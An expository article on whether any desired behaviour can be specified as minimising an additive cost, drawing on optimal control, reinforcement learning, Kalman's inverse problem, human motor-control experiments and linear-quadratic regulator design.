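# The Cost Hypothesis: Specifying Behaviour as Minimising a Cost, and the Limits of Doing So

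## Costs, rewards and behaviour chosen by minimisation

The cost hypothesis is the claim that any behaviour someone might want from an agent can be specified as minimising a cost. A rule assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the desired behaviour is whatever makes the expected total of those numbers as small as possible. Optimal control, the branch of engineering behind many autopilots and robots, specifies its problems this way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, does the same with the sign reversed, so the program maximises rewards instead of minimising costs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the same idea stated in terms of rewards. Judging the claim requires understanding what "minimising an expected total cost" means, which can be shown with an example of one robot and one puddle.

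### The parts of a decision problem

An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and its *environment* is everything else. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) assign anything the agent cannot change at will to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body. The calculation of reward also belongs there, because it defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it would have no fixed task.

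Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. For a robot crossing a yard, its position may be enough, but if its battery could run out on the way, the state must also include the charge. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *cost function* assigns each step a number, where lower is better, and the *horizon* is the number of steps whose costs count.

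In Bertsekas's *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (2019), x stands for the state, u for the action and g(x, u) for the cost of taking action u in state x. Over a horizon of n steps the total is

J = g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + … + g(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + h(xₙ)

where h is a terminal cost that depends on where things end up. A total of this kind, a sum of the costs of single steps, is an *additive cost*. Where chance plays a part, one policy can produce many different totals, and the quantity to minimise is the *expected total cost*: the average of those totals, each weighted by its probability.

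If the horizon is infinite, the total cost may be infinite too, and then behaviours can't be compared by their totals. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later costs. With a factor of 0.9, a cost counts in full now, at 90% one step later and at 81% the step after that. With a factor of 0, only the immediate step counts. The total is finite as long as the factor is below 1 and the costs are bounded. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that shares its main title with Sutton and Barto's book, gives a second reason for discounting: giving the near future more weight generally encourages an agent to reach its goals sooner. Tedrake (2024) notes in *Underactuated Robotics* that the total can also stay finite without discounting if the robot can reach a goal where it stops accruing cost.

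Reinforcement learning describes the same problem in different notation. The state is s, the action is a, and each step brings a reward r, where higher is better. The *return* is the sum of rewards along one course of events, discounted if a discount is in use, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Setting r = −g converts one description into the other. Every total changes sign, so the policy with the smallest expected cost has the largest expected return. In symbols, max f = −min(−f). In *Sequential Decision-Making*, a set of lecture notes covering both subjects, Herlau (2024) calls reward versus cost a "completely vacuous distinction".

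| | Optimal control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | controller | agent |
| What it acts on | system, or plant | environment |
| State | x | s |
| Action | u | a |
| Number for one step | cost g, lower is better | reward r = −g, higher is better |
| Discount factor | α | γ |
| Best expected total from a state onwards | optimal cost-to-go, J* | optimal value, v* = −J* |
| A run that ends | finite-step trajectory | episode |

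Both costs and rewards are in use for historical reasons. Optimal control got its name and much of its method in the 1950s, when Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of solving problems in which one decision follows another. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) had production lines, clinic schedules and department-store inventories in mind, and he maximised rather than minimised. His general formulation scores only the final state, while some of his worked examples add up returns stage by stage. Reinforcement learning has its roots in the psychology of animal learning. According to ACM (2025), the computing society that gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton its Turing Award, the two began turning reinforcement learning into a general framework in the early 1980s. They built on Markov decision processes, the mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under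 chance that Bellman had introduced in 1957. Sutton and Barto credit Chris Watkins's 1989 work with fully joining dynamic programming to learning.

### The robot and the puddle

A robot has to cross a yard to a charging post. One route takes 4 steps and goes through a puddle. The other takes 7 steps and stays dry. Each step costs 1, and stepping into the puddle costs an extra c.

A standard way to favour speed is to assign a cost of 1 to each step until arrival. Tedrake rewrites the problem of reaching a target in minimum time in this form, and Sutton and Barto's maze robot gets a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes. The extra cost c for getting wet is then measured in steps.

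The short route costs 4 + c and the dry route costs 7. The robot goes through the puddle if c is below 3 and round it if c is above 3. At exactly 3, the two routes tie. The robot's route follows from these costs, not from an instruction to avoid puddles or take a particular path. A designer who sets c at 3 treats one soaking as being as bad as three extra steps. Watching the robot reveals little about c, because values of 0 and 2.9 produce the same behaviour, as do 3.1 and three million. Real problems contain many such costs, and tuning them against one another is a large part of a control engineer's work.

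The same method works when outcomes are uncertain, with expected cost in place of cost. Suppose the puddle is dry on half of all days and the robot cannot tell in advance which days those are. The short route then has an expected cost of 4 + c/2, and the robot switches routes at c = 6.

Discounting also changes the value of c at which the robot switches routes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the puddle on the second step of the short route, the short route costs about 3.44 + 0.9c and the dry route about 5.22. The robot therefore switches at a c of about 1.98 instead of 3, because the dry route's three extra steps lie in the future and count for less. A discount factor may be introduced to keep sums finite, but it is still part of the specification of behaviour.

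Sometimes the whole specification depends on the discount factor. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement. Every run that ends in escape earns 1, however long it took, so the reward does not favour speed. With a discount factor below 1, an early escape would be worth more than a late one.

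### Solving the problem backwards

With two routes, it is enough to add up the cost of each and compare. Bellman observed that this approach quickly becomes impractical, because even a moderate number of stages and choices produces a huge number of possible policies. His solution was the *principle of optimality*: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. Bertsekas compares this to a road trip. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, then the Chicago to Boston part is also the fastest route between those two cities.

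So the calculation can begin at the end. The *cost-to-go* of a state is the lowest expected total cost from that state onwards. At the charging post it is 0. We assume for now that the robot cannot turn back, and label the squares on the short route W1, W2 (the puddle) and W3. W3 is one step from the post, so its cost-to-go is 1, and the cost-to-go of W2 is 2. The step from W1 lands in the puddle, so the cost-to-go of W1 is (1 + c) + 2, or 3 + c. The dry route has six squares between the start and the post, and their costs-to-go run from 1 to 6, counting back from the post. The robot has a choice only at the start. Stepping to W1 gives 1 + (3 + c) and stepping onto the dry route gives 1 + 6, so the cost-to-go of the start is the smaller of 4 + c and 7.

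The rule applied at every square was the same:

J\*(x) = min over u of [ g(x, u) + J\*(x′) ]

where x′ is the state that follows. This is the *Bellman equation*. With chance and a discount factor it becomes

J\*(x) = min over u of [ g(x, u) + α E J\*(x′) ]

where E stands for the average over the possible next states. The version in reinforcement learning is v\*(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ v\*(s′) ].

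Tassa (2011), in *Theory and Implementation of Biomimetic Motor Controllers*, describes the gain as replacing one minimisation over a whole sequence of policies with a sequence of minimisations over a single action. Once the costs-to-go are known, the agent need only look one step ahead and pick the action that minimises the bracketed expression, because J\* already accounts for all later costs.

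The saving is easier to see where routes branch. Bertsekas gives the example of a machine that must perform four operations, A, B, C and D, with A before B and C before D. If the machine starts with A, switching to B costs 2 and switching to C costs 3. The lowest cost of finishing is then 9 after A and B, but only 5 after A and C. Switching to C therefore gives the lower total, 8 rather than 11, even though the switch itself costs more.

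The exact calculation is impractical for large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. Much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to estimate the cost-to-go from experience, often without a prior model of what the actions do.

### What the sum contributes

The backward calculation works because costs are added together. The total from any square onwards is the cost of the next step plus the total from the square after it. The cost the robot has already accumulated adds the same amount to every option still open, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and one number per state is enough.

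Other ways of combining the steps lack this property. Suppose the robot carries glass, and the designer cares only about the worst single jolt. At a junction, one path brings a certain jolt of 3, and the other brings either no jolt or a jolt of 5, with even odds. If the robot has travelled smoothly so far, the expected worst jolt is 3 on the first path and 2.5 on the second, so it should take the second. If it has already taken a jolt of 3, the first path leaves the worst at 3, while the second leaves it at 3 or 5, an average of 4, so it should take the first. The best choice at the junction therefore depends on the earlier jolt. Under a sum, the earlier jolt would add 3 to both paths and would not affect the choice.

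*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) derives the same failure in general. When the cost is an expected maximum, the ordinary Bellman recursion fails because the best decision depends on the largest cost so far. The paper fixes this by adding that running maximum to the state. The fix is unnecessary when nothing is random, since the ordinary recursion then still works. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method to a range of other objectives by adding a summary of past rewards to the state and adjusting the rewards so that their ordinary sum reproduces the original objective. The summary stays small for the objectives the paper considers.

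Another option is to keep the objective and change the recursion. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) gives Bellman-like equations for several ways of combining rewards other than summing them. These can be used, for example, to seek the single best compound in drug discovery or to guard against the worst outcome in driving. Forms other than a sum can therefore work, but a sum is more practical because it needs no extra bookkeeping and the standard algorithms assume it.

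### Which changes to the numbers matter

If every cost in the yard is multiplied by 10, the short route costs 40 + 10c and the dry route 70, and the robot still switches at c = 3. Multiplying every cost by the same positive factor scales all expected totals equally and preserves their order, so the unit of cost is arbitrary. Multiplying only the puddle's cost would change how bad puddles are relative to everything else.

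Subtracting 2 from the original cost of every step changes the robot's behaviour, even though the goal and the penalty for getting wet stay the same. An ordinary step now costs −1, which is a reward of 1. The short route totals c − 4 and the dry route −7, so the robot takes the longer dry route even when c is 0 and there is no puddle to avoid. If the robot can also turn back, it does better still by never arriving, because each extra pair of steps to and fro lowers the total by 2, so no lowest total exists. A discount factor of 0.9 does not fix this, since wandering for ever totals −10, against about −5.2 for the dry route.

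Adding a constant b to the cost or reward of every step changes a run's total by b times the number of steps, which favours short runs or long ones unless all runs are equally long. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that a constant shift leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible continuations from any given state have the same length. Tasks that never end or have a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that stop on success or failure often do not.

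When the robot arrives, it stops and incurs no further cost, so the cost of each extra step is compared with zero. Suppose instead that the robot stays at the post for ever at a cost of 0 per step, and that the subtraction of 2 applies to those steps too. Walking then costs −1 per step and resting at the post costs −2. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy's total falls by exactly 20, so the policies return to their original order.

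Whether the reward for each step should be positive or negative depends on the task. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright, and one sound specification gives it a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. This works because the cart should keep going as long as possible, but the same reward keeps the delivery robot walking in circles.

Another kind of change preserves the best policies even where a constant shift does not. Each state is assigned a number Φ, with 0 at every end state, and each step's cost increases by Φ of the state it reaches minus Φ of the state it leaves. The intermediate numbers cancel along any route to the post, so the totals of all routes from the same start change by the same amount, and walking in a circle gains nothing. (With discounting, Φ of the state reached is multiplied by the discount factor, and the cancellation still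 works.) *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem behind this, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. For discounted tasks without an end, the converse also holds, so no other change that depends only on the step taken, apart from positive scaling and a constant shift, is guaranteed to preserve the best policies whatever the task.

The position of zero causes trouble when rewards are learned rather than written by hand. A common method infers a reward function from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour, assuming that they favour the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step raises both sums equally and doesn't affect the choices, so the data cannot show whether an extra step is a gain or a loss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*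 reports that this problem arose "dramatically" in its experiments. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), describes one remedy, which is to continue every finished run with endless steps at a reward of 0. This gives the learned rewards a fixed zero. The same paper suggests that the problem may partly explain why researchers often force every task to last a fixed number of steps.

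## What the cost hypothesis claims, and whether it is trivially true

The delivery robot's route followed from two numbers, the cost of a step and the cost of a soaking. The cost hypothesis claims that any behaviour anyone might want can likewise be specified as minimising a cost. Herlau uses the name without crediting it to anyone, and the claim is best read as the cost form of Sutton's reward hypothesis. Herlau concedes that many people will find it not quite right, because of things like curiosity, intuition and artistry, but adds that nobody has yet found it easy to replace.

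Whether the cost hypothesis is right depends a good deal on which claim is meant. There are at least four, worded almost identically, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Four claims in similar words

The cost hypothesis is that, for any behaviour a designer wants, there is some additive cost whose minimisation produces it. This is a claim about specification, and it implies nothing about how easily the designer can find that cost or what goes on inside the agent. A single behaviour that someone wants and that no additive cost makes optimal would refute it.

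Sutton's 2004 version holds that any goal or purpose can usefully be understood as maximising the expected total of a "received scalar signal", a single number that reaches the agent step by step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to make each phrase precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They treat a goal as a preference relation, which ranks histories (full sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over histories. The hypothesis is then true if, for every such ranking, there is a reward function whose expected sum, discounted if necessary, puts policies in the same order. The word "received" leaves open whether the agent works out the reward from its own observations or an outside observer supplies it, and they treat both cases.

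This requires more than the cost hypothesis does, because the reward has to get the whole ranking right, not only the top. Puddle costs of 3.1 and three million send the robot along the same dry route, but they rank the alternatives differently. With a cost of 3.1, wading through the puddle is better than a dry ramble of 50 steps, and with a cost of three million it is much worse. The choice between the two numbers therefore matters only to someone who cares about the ranking below the best behaviour.

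A goal would refute Sutton's claim if no sum of rewards could reproduce its ranking, but it is hard to agree on what counts as a goal. No reward can match the preferences of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A would need a higher reward than itself. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal is circular in this way. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim partly true by the definition of a goal.

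Sutton has also discussed the hypothesis as an account of human beings. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 conversation in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas separated reward from pleasure. An athlete may put up with painful training because the reward lies in a later achievement. This distinction answers the objection that people often choose what hurts, but it also makes the claim harder to test on people, since nobody can infer the reward from what a person feels. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the three "dogmas" that have shaped modern reinforcement learning.

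*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes another claim, that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence all arise because they help an agent maximise reward, so none of them needs a separate objective. Sutton is a co-author, but a footnote warns against confusing this hypothesis with the reward hypothesis. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and eventually build a corporation. The reward is very simple, and all the complexity comes from the environment. The paper's main example of an existing system is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every earlier move, and discovered new opening sequences.

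This claim neither implies the cost hypothesis nor follows from it. Collecting pebbles could produce a general intelligence even if some goals have no reward function, and every goal could have a reward function even if no learner ever became intelligent by maximising one. Bowling and colleagues connect the two through the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". If that definition is right, and every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

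Part of the argument in *Reward is enough* is close to true by definition, because an agent that really maximises reward must have any ability that raises it. The rest is open to evidence. The hypothesis would be weaker if the best pebble collector in a world like ours turned out to be a fairly simple machine, or if powerful learners kept stalling in such a world. But Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience learning takes, so a defender could always blame the algorithm when a learner stalls.

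Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation does not explain knowledge, language or imitation. Glukhov traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory, and sees a large overlap with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Doubtful origins would not make the hypothesis false. Silver and colleagues had already answered the comparison with behaviourism by arguing that a reinforcement learning agent may build and use an internal state.

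The last of the four, which Tassa calls the "motor optimality hypothesis", is the claim that biological behaviour maximises performance with respect to goals that the animal measures internally. Tassa places it at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level of analysis, which concerns what problem a system solves and why. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with many accounts of how the brain solves the problem and with what tissue. It could be false even if costs can specify every behaviour, because an engineer can write a cost for a robot whether or not animals minimise one. An experimenter can test the hypothesis by inferring a cost from movements in one situation and checking whether the same cost predicts movements in another.

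### Why some cost always fits

It is hard to find a counterexample to the cost hypothesis because a cost can be defined from the behaviour itself. Given any policy, we can assign a cost of 0 to each step that follows it and 1 to each step that departs from it. Following the policy then has a total cost of 0, which is the lowest possible, so the policy is optimal. For example, there is a cost that makes it optimal for the robot to walk round the puddle twice, stop at the gate and then go to the charging post. This cost needs a record of past events to distinguish the first circuit from the second, but the hypothesis does not rule that out.

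Behaviour that has to be random is a partial exception. Suppose the robot should toss a coin to choose between the two routes. A cost can assign zero to both routes, which makes tossing the coin optimal, but always taking the dry route is then optimal too.

Researchers who use cost functions know the copying trick well. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, call such a cost "degenerate" and conclude that it means little to ask whether a movement is optimal, and more to ask what its costs are. In a set of lecture slides, *Synthesis of complex movements with optimal control*, Todorov describes observing something, imagining what could have been observed instead, imagining costs over all of these possibilities, and picking a cost that makes the observation optimal. The last step can be repeated to find other such costs. For this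 reason Todorov calls optimality a "meta-theory", which becomes a theory only when somebody commits to a particular cost. Silver and colleagues also accept that some reward exists for any behaviour, but they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger.

A similar trick works for Sutton's claim about goals. Suppose a utility function can represent a designer's preferences, meaning that it gives each whole history a number and that ranking options by expected utility reproduces the preferences. Let the reward for each step be the resulting change in utility. If the utility starts at 0 and is 2, 1 and 5 after three successive steps, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5, the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues observe that their version of the reward hypothesis then holds trivially. However, the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it,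 so an agent with limited memory or an outside observer may be unable to compute it.

A copying cost is of no use to a designer, because writing one requires already knowing the right action in every situation, and anyone who knows that can program the policy directly. Bowling and colleagues make a related objection to defining goals as behaviour. On that definition, the computation involved in intelligence is reduced to carrying out a policy that somebody has already supplied, or rewriting it in a different form. They prefer to define goals before specifying an environment, so that the agent still has to discover how to achieve them in the environment it meets.

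### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the question in a form that has a definite answer. Given a controller that already exists, is there a cost of some reasonable kind that it minimises? Engineers call this the inverse problem of optimal control, because the usual problem starts from the cost and looks for the controller. A system with a single variable shows what is at stake:

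dx/dt = x + u

Here x is the deviation from a target and u is the controller's push. With no push, the deviation grows exponentially, much as a pole balanced on end falls faster the further it has tipped. If the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, then u = −kx, where k is the *gain*. Substituting gives dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so every gain above 1 stabilises the system by making the deviation die away, while a gain below 1 lets it grow.

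Now consider costs of the form

∫ (q x² + r u²) dt

taken over all future time. The integral is the continuous-time counterpart of a sum over steps. The term q x² charges for being off target and r u² charges for effort, where q is not negative and r is positive. If the deviation starts at 1, its value at time t is e^((1−k)t), and the total cost of using gain k works out as

J(k) = (q + r k²) / (2(k − 1))

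This is lowest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, which happens when

k² − 2k = q/r, or k = 1 + √(1 + q/r)

No controller of another form does better, which is a standard result. Since q/r is at least 0, the best gain is at least 2. Gains between 1 and 2 also bring the system back to its target, but no cost in this family makes them optimal.

The case q = 0, where only effort counts, shows why. A gain of 1.5 begins with a gentler push than a gain of 2, but the deviation takes twice as long to fade, so the controller pushes for longer. The total effort is 2.25r with a gain of 1.5 and 2r with a gain of 2. (A gain of 2 takes the least effort of any gain that stabilises the system. If the controller may let the system run away, doing nothing takes even less.) For 1.5 to satisfy the equation, q would have to be −0.75r, which would mean that being off target lowers the cost.

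The claim that a controller minimises some cost can therefore be false within this family, but it is always true if costs outside the family are allowed. For example, the copying cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when u = −1.5x and positive otherwise, so it makes a gain of 1.5 optimal but adds no information about the controller. It expands to u² + 3xu + 2.25x², and Kalman's question, in the form given here, excludes the middle term, which depends jointly on the push and the deviation. Similarly, (u + 0.5x)² makes a gain of 0.5 optimal even though the deviation grows for ever with that gain, so being optimal for some cost doesn't show that a controller is any good.

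A controller's behaviour also does not determine a unique cost. A gain of 3 is optimal for 3x² + u², for 300x² + 100u² (the same cost in smaller units), and for the copying cost (u + 3x)². However long someone watched this system, they could not tell 3x² + u² from (u + 3x)².

They could tell by changing the system. If it becomes dx/dt = 4x + u, the deviation, left alone, grows at four times the rate. Minimising 3x² + u² now gives a gain of 4 + √19, or about 8.4, which brings the deviation back to zero. For (u + 3x)² the best gain is still 3, which is now too weak, so the deviation grows without limit while the cost stays at zero. Someone who wrote 3x² + u² because they wanted small deviations and little effort would therefore get a sensible controller for the new system, while someone who copied the old controller into a cost would get the old controller again.

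### What gives the claim content

The cost hypothesis has content only if it limits which costs are allowed. One kind of limit restricts what the cost may depend on. Kalman's question has an interesting answer because the cost must penalise error and effort separately. In reinforcement learning, the usual limit is that a reward should be *Markov*, depending only on the latest state and action. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward, with a suitable discount, exists only for preferences that meet a further condition on top of the standard ones for utility. Limits like these make the word "any" in "any desired behaviour" harder to defend. If someone has a good reason to want a gain of 1.5, they have a counterexample to the hypothesis restricted to Kalman's costs.

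Another limit is that the cost should be much shorter to state than the behaviour it produces. In the yard, two numbers replace a list of actions for every square, and the saving grows with the size of the yard. Todorov likewise advises keeping the assumptions of a theory of movement as simple and as well justified in advance as possible, while looking for the most elaborate predictions possible.

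Tassa's simulated walker is a good example. It has a trunk and two legs of three segments each, and 23 numbers describe its state. The cost at each moment is

(v − 2)² − 0.1h + 0.01‖c‖²

where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the top of the trunk and c is the list of muscle activations. The walker should move forward at a speed of 2, keep its trunk up and not strain its muscles. Nothing in the formula refers to knees, feet or steps, yet minimising it produced an upright walking gait, and from different starting guesses the calculation converged to the same one. The cost didn't do all the work. Tassa also required the movement to repeat in a fixed cycle and kept the joints within realistic angles. Even so, the behaviour is far richer than the specification, which is the reverse of what happens with a copying cost.

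Simplicity is awkward to measure, because a description that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another. Transfer to new settings is a more practical demand. A cost that captures what somebody wants should go on producing the right behaviour when the circumstances change, as 3x² + u² did when the system became more unstable. The copying cost for the yard fails at once, since in a different yard it either gives no route or gives the wrong one. Transfer needs no agreed measure of simplicity, and an experimenter can check it. It can also test whether a cost inferred from someone's behaviour reflects anything beyond the behaviour it came from. (Learning costs from demonstrations depends on this too.)

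### Do people move so as to minimise a cost?

Human movement is a natural case for the transfer test. A hand can reach a cup of coffee along infinitely many paths, but the 2025 review *Embodied sensorimotor control* points out that people's movements are remarkably similar across attempts and between individuals. A cost function could explain this similarity because it picks one of the many paths that would succeed. According to the 2023 review *Neuromuscular control*, optimality principles have been the predominant approach to this problem in biomechanics and motor control for the past half-century.

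Tassa describes one observation that favours the approach, which is that repeated movements tend to vary much more in respects that don't matter to the task than in those that do. If the brain planned a detailed path and a lower-level mechanism followed it without access to the goal, there would be no obvious reason for this difference. A controller that minimises a cost would correct the errors that affect the goal and save effort on the others.

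Agreeing on the cost has been much harder. The 2019 article *Bridging Dynamical Systems and Optimal Trajectory Approaches to Speech Motor Control* lists total muscle activation, the change in torque at the joints, the curvature of the path, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as candidates. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, observe that most of the costs proposed for arm movements agree with experimental data, so it remains unclear which principles the brain actually relies on. As with the two costs for a gain of 3, more than one cost fits the behaviour, so fitting recorded movements is too easy a test.

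Berniker and colleagues tried the harder one. Eight young adults sat in front of a screen and held a handle that measured force but did not move. A cursor crossed the screen from left to right in about 1.7 seconds, and pushing or pulling on the handle accelerated it up or down as if it were a mass of 80 kilograms. Participants earned up to 100 points for finishing on a target halfway up the right-hand edge, and fewer the further they missed. The scoring rule was the same in every setting.

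The physics differed between settings. In the plain setting, only the participant's force moved the cursor. In the cliff setting, an extra force of 65 newtons pushed the cursor down whenever it dropped below the middle of the screen, and getting it back took a lot of effort. Two further settings combined the cliff with random disturbances, small in one and large in the other. Each setting had 50 practice trials and 300 scored ones, and the analysis used the last 200 successful trials, when behaviour had settled.

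For each participant, the researchers fitted a cost using only the plain setting. The cost penalised the squares of position, velocity, force and the rate of change of force. They fixed the weight on the final position to match the points on offer and fitted the remaining seven parameters, including the participant's motor noise. They then calculated what someone minimising that cost would do in the other settings and compared this with what the participant did. For the cliff settings, they looked only at trials that began above the cliff.

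| Setting | Correlation of cursor paths | Peak height above the middle, people | Peak height above the middle, model | Failed tests out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (cost fitted here) | 0.97 | 2.6 cm | 2.6 cm | 19 |
| Cliff | 0.94 | 2.6 cm | 3.1 cm | 25 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 0.88 | 7.0 cm | 8.9 cm | 29 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 0.95 | 10.0 cm | 11.7 cm | 27 |

The 32 tests in each setting compare each of the eight people with their own model on four measures: peak height, average height and the strongest force in each direction. A test failed if the person and the model differed statistically significantly. Every person had at least one failed test in every setting.

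So the paths correlate closely, yet most of the tests fail. Both can happen because a correlation can be high when the model's path has the right shape but the wrong size, and with this many trials even a modest difference in size can be statistically significant. The 19 in the top row is the most awkward number, because more than half the tests failed in the setting from which the researchers had taken the cost. People's strongest downward force there averaged 7.2 newtons, while the model's averaged 3.8. A cost of this form evidently could not describe the participants even in that setting, so its failures elsewhere don't show that people's costs change from one setting to the next.

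Berniker and colleagues likewise concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out that people were minimising one constant cost. Perhaps the participants needed more practice, or the true cost has terms that the squares leave out. People may also use different costs for different tasks, or choose movements without using a cost function. A study of eight people doing one unusual task is too limited to distinguish between these explanations.

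The experiment shows that the fitted costs contained more than a copy of the data. A copying cost taken from the plain setting would have predicted that people would keep following their old path, which peaked at 2.6 centimetres, regardless of the cliff and the disturbances. With large disturbances, their path peaked at 10 centimetres, and the fitted costs had predicted 11.7. For future work, Berniker and colleagues suggest comparing candidate costs by how well each explains the data and refining the better ones. This would replace the search for the one true cost with a description that can be made as precise as anyone wants.

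## How control engineers use cost functions

Researchers who study movement start with behaviour and look for a cost that explains it. Control engineers start with a cost, compute the controller that minimises it and install that controller in a machine. When they dislike the result, they usually change the cost and compute again. The cost is then a means of obtaining a controller that they judge by some other standard, so the success of optimal control is weaker evidence for the cost hypothesis than it would be if the cost fully stated what they wanted.

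### The linear-quadratic regulator

In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), a commentary on his 2026 Berkeley lecture course on feedback, the computer scientist Ben Recht calls the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, the core problem of optimal control. A regulator holds a system at a target. The LQR is linear because the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the controller's action, and quadratic because the cost is a sum of squares.

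Suppose x is a cart's distance from a mark and u is how far the controller moves it in one step, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

Each step costs q x² + r u², which charges for error and effort as Kalman's costs did, with no discount and no final step. Doubling the starting distance doubles every push in the best plan and quadruples its cost, so the cost-to-go has the form P x² for some number P. The Bellman equation becomes

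P x² = min over u of [ q x² + r u² + P (x + u)² ]

The bracket is smallest at u = −kx, where the gain k is P/(P + r). Putting that back gives P² = q(P + r), and so P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2. With q = 1 and a cart that starts 10 units from the mark, the results are:

| r | Gain k | First push | Distance after one step | Steps until within 5% of the starting distance | Largest factor by which pushes can be too strong |
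|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 10 | 7.4 |

The unit of cost is arbitrary, so only the ratio q/r matters. An engineer who is unsure of the ratio tries several and keeps the one whose response looks right. (The last column is about modelling errors, which the cost does not mention. If the motor moves the cart more than 2/k times as far as intended, the cart overshoots by more each time.)

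For a machine with several state variables and several motors, the weights become matrices Q and R. In the simplest case, the matrices give each variable's square its own weight. The equation for P becomes the matrix *Riccati equation*, which standard software can solve. The controller is again linear, u = −Kx.

Choosing the weights takes more judgement than solving the equation. Murray (2010), in *Optimization-Based Control*, gives a rule from the textbook writers Bryson and Ho, which is to weight each variable by one over the square of its largest acceptable value, then adjust by trial and error. In Murray's model of a hovering jump jet, a sideways error of 1 centimetre counts as much as a vertical error of 10 centimetres, so their weights are 100 to 1. The aircraft then corrected sideways errors much faster than with equal weights, but it oscillated slightly and needed large forces. No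 other controller has a lower total cost under these weights, so an engineer who objects to the oscillation or the forces wants something the cost doesn't fully specify. Bryson and Ho's rule includes trial and error for this reason.

### What the squares leave out

Customers tend to ask for limits on overshoot, settling time and force, and for a machine that still works when the model is slightly wrong. None of these requirements appears explicitly in the quadratic cost q x² + r u².

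Overshoot shows how indirect the connection between a cost function and the behaviour a customer wants can be. Murray solves the case of a controller that pushes a brick of unit mass across a frictionless surface towards a mark, with a cost based on the squares of the position and the force. Raising the weight on position makes the brick reach the mark faster, but the damping ratio, which determines the overshoot, stays at 0.707. The brick therefore always overshoots by about 4% of its starting distance, so no setting of that weight can satisfy a customer who will accept only 2%.

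Adding a third term to the cost, w times the square of the velocity, reduces the overshoot. With the other two weights at 1, a w of about 0.43 brings it down to 2%. Tedrake works the case w = 1, which gives about 0.4%. An engineer who chooses 0.43 need not object to speed itself, because the number is calculated from the 2% target.

A quadratic cost also leaves out limits on force. A linear controller pushes in proportion to the deviation, so the cart with r = 0.1 would need a push of 920 from a distance of 1,000, even if its motor couldn't deliver it. Tedrake contrasts this kind of cost with minimising the time taken to bring a brick to a mark using a force of at most 1. The fastest policy accelerates fully towards the mark and then brakes fully, covering a distance of 1 from rest in 2 units of time. Under a quadratic cost, the brick approaches the mark exponentially and never quite reaches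 it. "Bring the brick to the mark" describes both policies, so someone still has to choose between them.

### The stability margins and Doyle's counterexample

The cost also has no term for tolerance of modelling errors, yet the continuous-time regulator can tolerate considerable errors. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) requires positive weights and no term that mixes state and push. Under these conditions, the system remains stable if its true response to the controller is at least half as strong as modelled, with no upper limit. The unstable system dx/dt = x + u, used earlier for Kalman's inverse problem, shows where the half comes from. Every optimal gain for that system is at least 2, and stability requires a gain above 1.

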